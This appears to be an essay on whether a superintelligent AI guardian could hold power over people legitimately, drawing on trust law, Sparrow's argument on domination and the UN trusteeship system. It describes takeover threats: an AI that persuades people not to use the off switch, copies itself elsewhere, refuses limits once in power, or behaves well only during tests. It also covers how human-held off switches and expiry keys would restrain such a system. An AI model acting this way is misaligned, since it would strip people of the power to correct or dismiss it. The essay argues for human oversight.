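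One reply is that a trustee's duties can arise without a settlor. Oxford Law Blogs (2020) presents an argument that parenthood is a fiduciary relationship, in which one person holds powers for another's benefit. The law gives parents powers over their children, such as deciding where the family will live, and parents must use them on the children's behalf. On this view, any profit a fiduciary makes in that role belongs to the person they act for, though the fiduciary may recover expenses. If this rule applied to a superintelligence, any factories, computers or land it gained by governing would belong to the people it governed. It could use what it needed for the work but could not build up its own fortune. This limit would be useful because a guardian that kept growing richer would become harder to remove each year.

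The reply explains why a powerful guardian would have duties, but not why it should have its power in the first place. The state gives parents their legal powers and can revoke them, while a superintelligence might have no authority above it.

Pike suggests that the common-law duty to rescue could strengthen the trust model. He writes about children, but the idea extends to a guardian that nobody appointed. A lifeguard who sees a man drowning does not need his permission to pull him out, and may hold him while he struggles. Once he is safe, she has to let him go. Likewise, a superintelligence that took control of nuclear missiles to stop a war might be justified in doing so without a vote, but its authority would end when the danger did. But some dangers, such as engineered plagues, may never end completely. The rescuer would then have a permanent excuse to stay in control, unless somebody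 else could declare the emergency over.

### A kind master

In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2023) argues that good intentions would not solve the problem. He starts from a 1970 remark by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, that if people were lucky, computers might keep them as pets. Many researchers have since tried to work out how to keep such machines friendly, but Sparrow replies that people kept by friendly machines would still be pets.

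He relies on the philosopher Philip Pettit's version of the republican idea of freedom, the idea behind Oberman's measure of power. On Pettit's account, one party dominates another if it can interfere arbitrarily in choices that the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces the powerful party to take account of the other's interests as the other sees them. A dog allowed to run all over the house is still unfree, because its owner could shut the door at any time. People under a benevolent superintelligence would also be unfree, even if it never interfered with anyone.

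Sparrow considers three ways of avoiding this conclusion:

1. The superintelligence might ask people what they want and then carry it out. He grants that this is an improvement, but a government is compatible with freedom only if citizens can stop it when it fails to convince them. The final check is their ability to overthrow it, and a superintelligence could defeat any attempt.
2. It might never want to turn against people. Sparrow answers that people would still be unfree, because it could harm them if it ever did want to.
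3. Its design might make it impossible for it to want to. This could preserve freedom, but he doubts that anyone could impose such limits on a superintelligence. If they succeeded, its fixed idea of people's interests might drift apart from their own.

He also borrows Pettit's "eyeball test" of whether people can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery. People who survived only because a machine allowed it would have a strong incentive to please it. Even if the superintelligence made no threats, an engineer might keep quiet about a fault in its plans, and a newspaper might drop a critical story.

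A critic could object that if the mere capacity to interfere takes away freedom, nobody has ever been free, since any democracy's army could overthrow its government and a large enough majority could enslave a minority. But soldiers can refuse orders, majorities split, and foreign countries sometimes intervene. Domination seems to come in degrees, and a superintelligence with decisive power would be at the extreme end.

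People might lose little under a guardian that was certain never to interfere. They would have no reason to be afraid, and some might not mind their lower status. For them, Sparrow's argument may show only that superintelligent care is undignified. The argument has more force against a guardian that holds choices in trust, because such a guardian promises to hand them over later. If the voters of 2100 can receive their constitution only because the superintelligence still chooses to hand it over, they have no secure right to it.

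Sparrow concludes that people should reconsider whether to research AI if it may lead to superintelligence, although he allows that in some circumstances they should accept becoming its pets. He does not discuss a temporary guardian. Parents also have enormous power over a small child, but hardly anyone calls this slavery, partly because the power ends and partly because courts can intervene. A superintelligence's power over people might be acceptable on the same terms, but only if people could enforce them.

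### Supervision without power

The United Nations trusteeship system relied on reports, petitions and inspections, and its record shows that these achieve little alone. Article 86 of the UN Charter gave half of the seats on the Trusteeship Council to states that governed trust territories. Article 87 allowed visiting missions only at times agreed with the trustee.

In April 1954, people from the Marshall Islands, which the United States held in trust, used their right to petition the United Nations. *Petition from the Marshallese People* (United Nations, 1954) complains about "the explosion of lethal weapons within our home islands", meaning American nuclear tests. The petitioners begin by assuring the UN that they are not rejecting the United States as their governing authority. According to the US State Department's *Trusteeship Council Action on the Marshallese Petition Concerning Nuclear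 Tests*, three draft resolutions failed in the Council's committee on petitions, one from the Soviet Union, one from Belgium, France and Britain, and one from India. The tests continued until 1958, and OHCHR, the UN's human rights office, counts 67 in all.

The islands were also a "strategic area" under the Charter, so the Security Council had the final say over them. In the Council, the United States could veto any binding decision against itself. A superintelligence that ran the courts could likewise block any ruling against itself.

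Supervision did have some value. Julius Nyerere, the leader of Tanganyika's nationalist party, put its case to the Council in New York, and British ministers had to defend their policy in public. This helped people who already had other ways to put pressure on Britain. Under superintelligent care, a petition would do little more than inform the guardian of something it probably knew already.

### Powers that people keep

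People could do better by never handing over certain powers, such as command of the armed forces, control of the largest computing centres, or the right to dismiss the superintelligence by a vote. These powers are real only if people can use them without the superintelligence's cooperation. A legal right to dismiss it is no protection if the superintelligence counts the votes and commands the police. Physical control is better, but Hinton warns that a superintelligence could persuade whoever held the off switch not to use it. Persuasion would be harder if any one of several groups in different countries could suspend the superintelligence's power for a week, and all of them had to agree before restoring it, because it would have to convince every group.

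People must also be able to survive dismissing the superintelligence. If their water supply would fail that day, they could not safely dismiss it. They would need to practise, perhaps by having a different province each year run its own water, courts and food supply for a month, with the superintelligence standing by to prevent deaths. These exercises would be expensive and sometimes embarrassing, but they would be the best available evidence that the dismissal power still worked.

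Expiry clauses have a similar weakness, since an end date in a statute would not bind a guardian that could ignore statutes. An end date built into the superintelligence's computers might bind it. For example, the computers could stop working every five years unless people approved new keys for them. This would fail if the superintelligence could make its own computers or copy itself elsewhere, so people would have to prevent both from the beginning, while they still could.

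Several superintelligences might restrain one another. Suppose there are three, any one of them can block an abuse of power, and each has a 10 per cent chance of going along with it. If these chances are independent, all three will go along with it only 0.1 per cent of the time. But developers often use similar methods and data. If there is also a 5 per cent chance of a shared flaw that makes all three go along, the total risk is

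$$0.05+0.95\times 0.001\approx 5.1\%,$$

about fifty times as high. Three systems from the same factory would add very little safety.

They might also have interests in common. Key's *Memorandum From the Assistant Secretary of State for International Organization Affairs* describes how Mason Sears, the American member of the mission to Tanganyika, supported the timetable in a personal capacity. Britain and Belgium protested to Washington, which instructed him to tell the Council that the United States opposed the idea. All three countries were trustees themselves. Superintelligences that each governed a region might likewise prefer not to set a precedent by making one of them leave.

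Sparrow would presumably say that a pet with three owners is still a pet. That is right if the three systems can settle everything among themselves, but less clearly so if none of them can act on constitutional questions without a human vote, because people would then hold a power that each system needed.

All these safeguards depend on limits that people set before they transfer power, because the superintelligence could refuse them afterwards. Sparrow's worry about freezing its mistakes is a reason to keep the limits few and simple. Its designers could forbid it to extend its own term, to interfere with votes on its dismissal, or to alter these two rules, and leave everything else open to correction. They would still have to verify that it had accepted the limits and was not merely behaving well during tests. Nobody yet knows how to do this reliably, which is a strong reason not to give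 a superintelligence decisive power.

AI developers' published principles still put AI systems under human oversight. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models (January 2026) gives priority to not undermining appropriate oversight during the present phase of AI development, and Microsoft's draft code of conduct (September 2026) requires its models to accept shutdown. As long as this holds in practice, people decide how much authority to hand over, and they can retrain a system if they have set its limits badly. If the relationship reversed, people would need the system's consent to correct it or to add any safeguard they had not already built.

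People should transfer powers to AI systems one at a time, and take each power back for a while before transferring the next. If a city handed over its electricity grid and could not take it back, it would at least find out before handing over its police.
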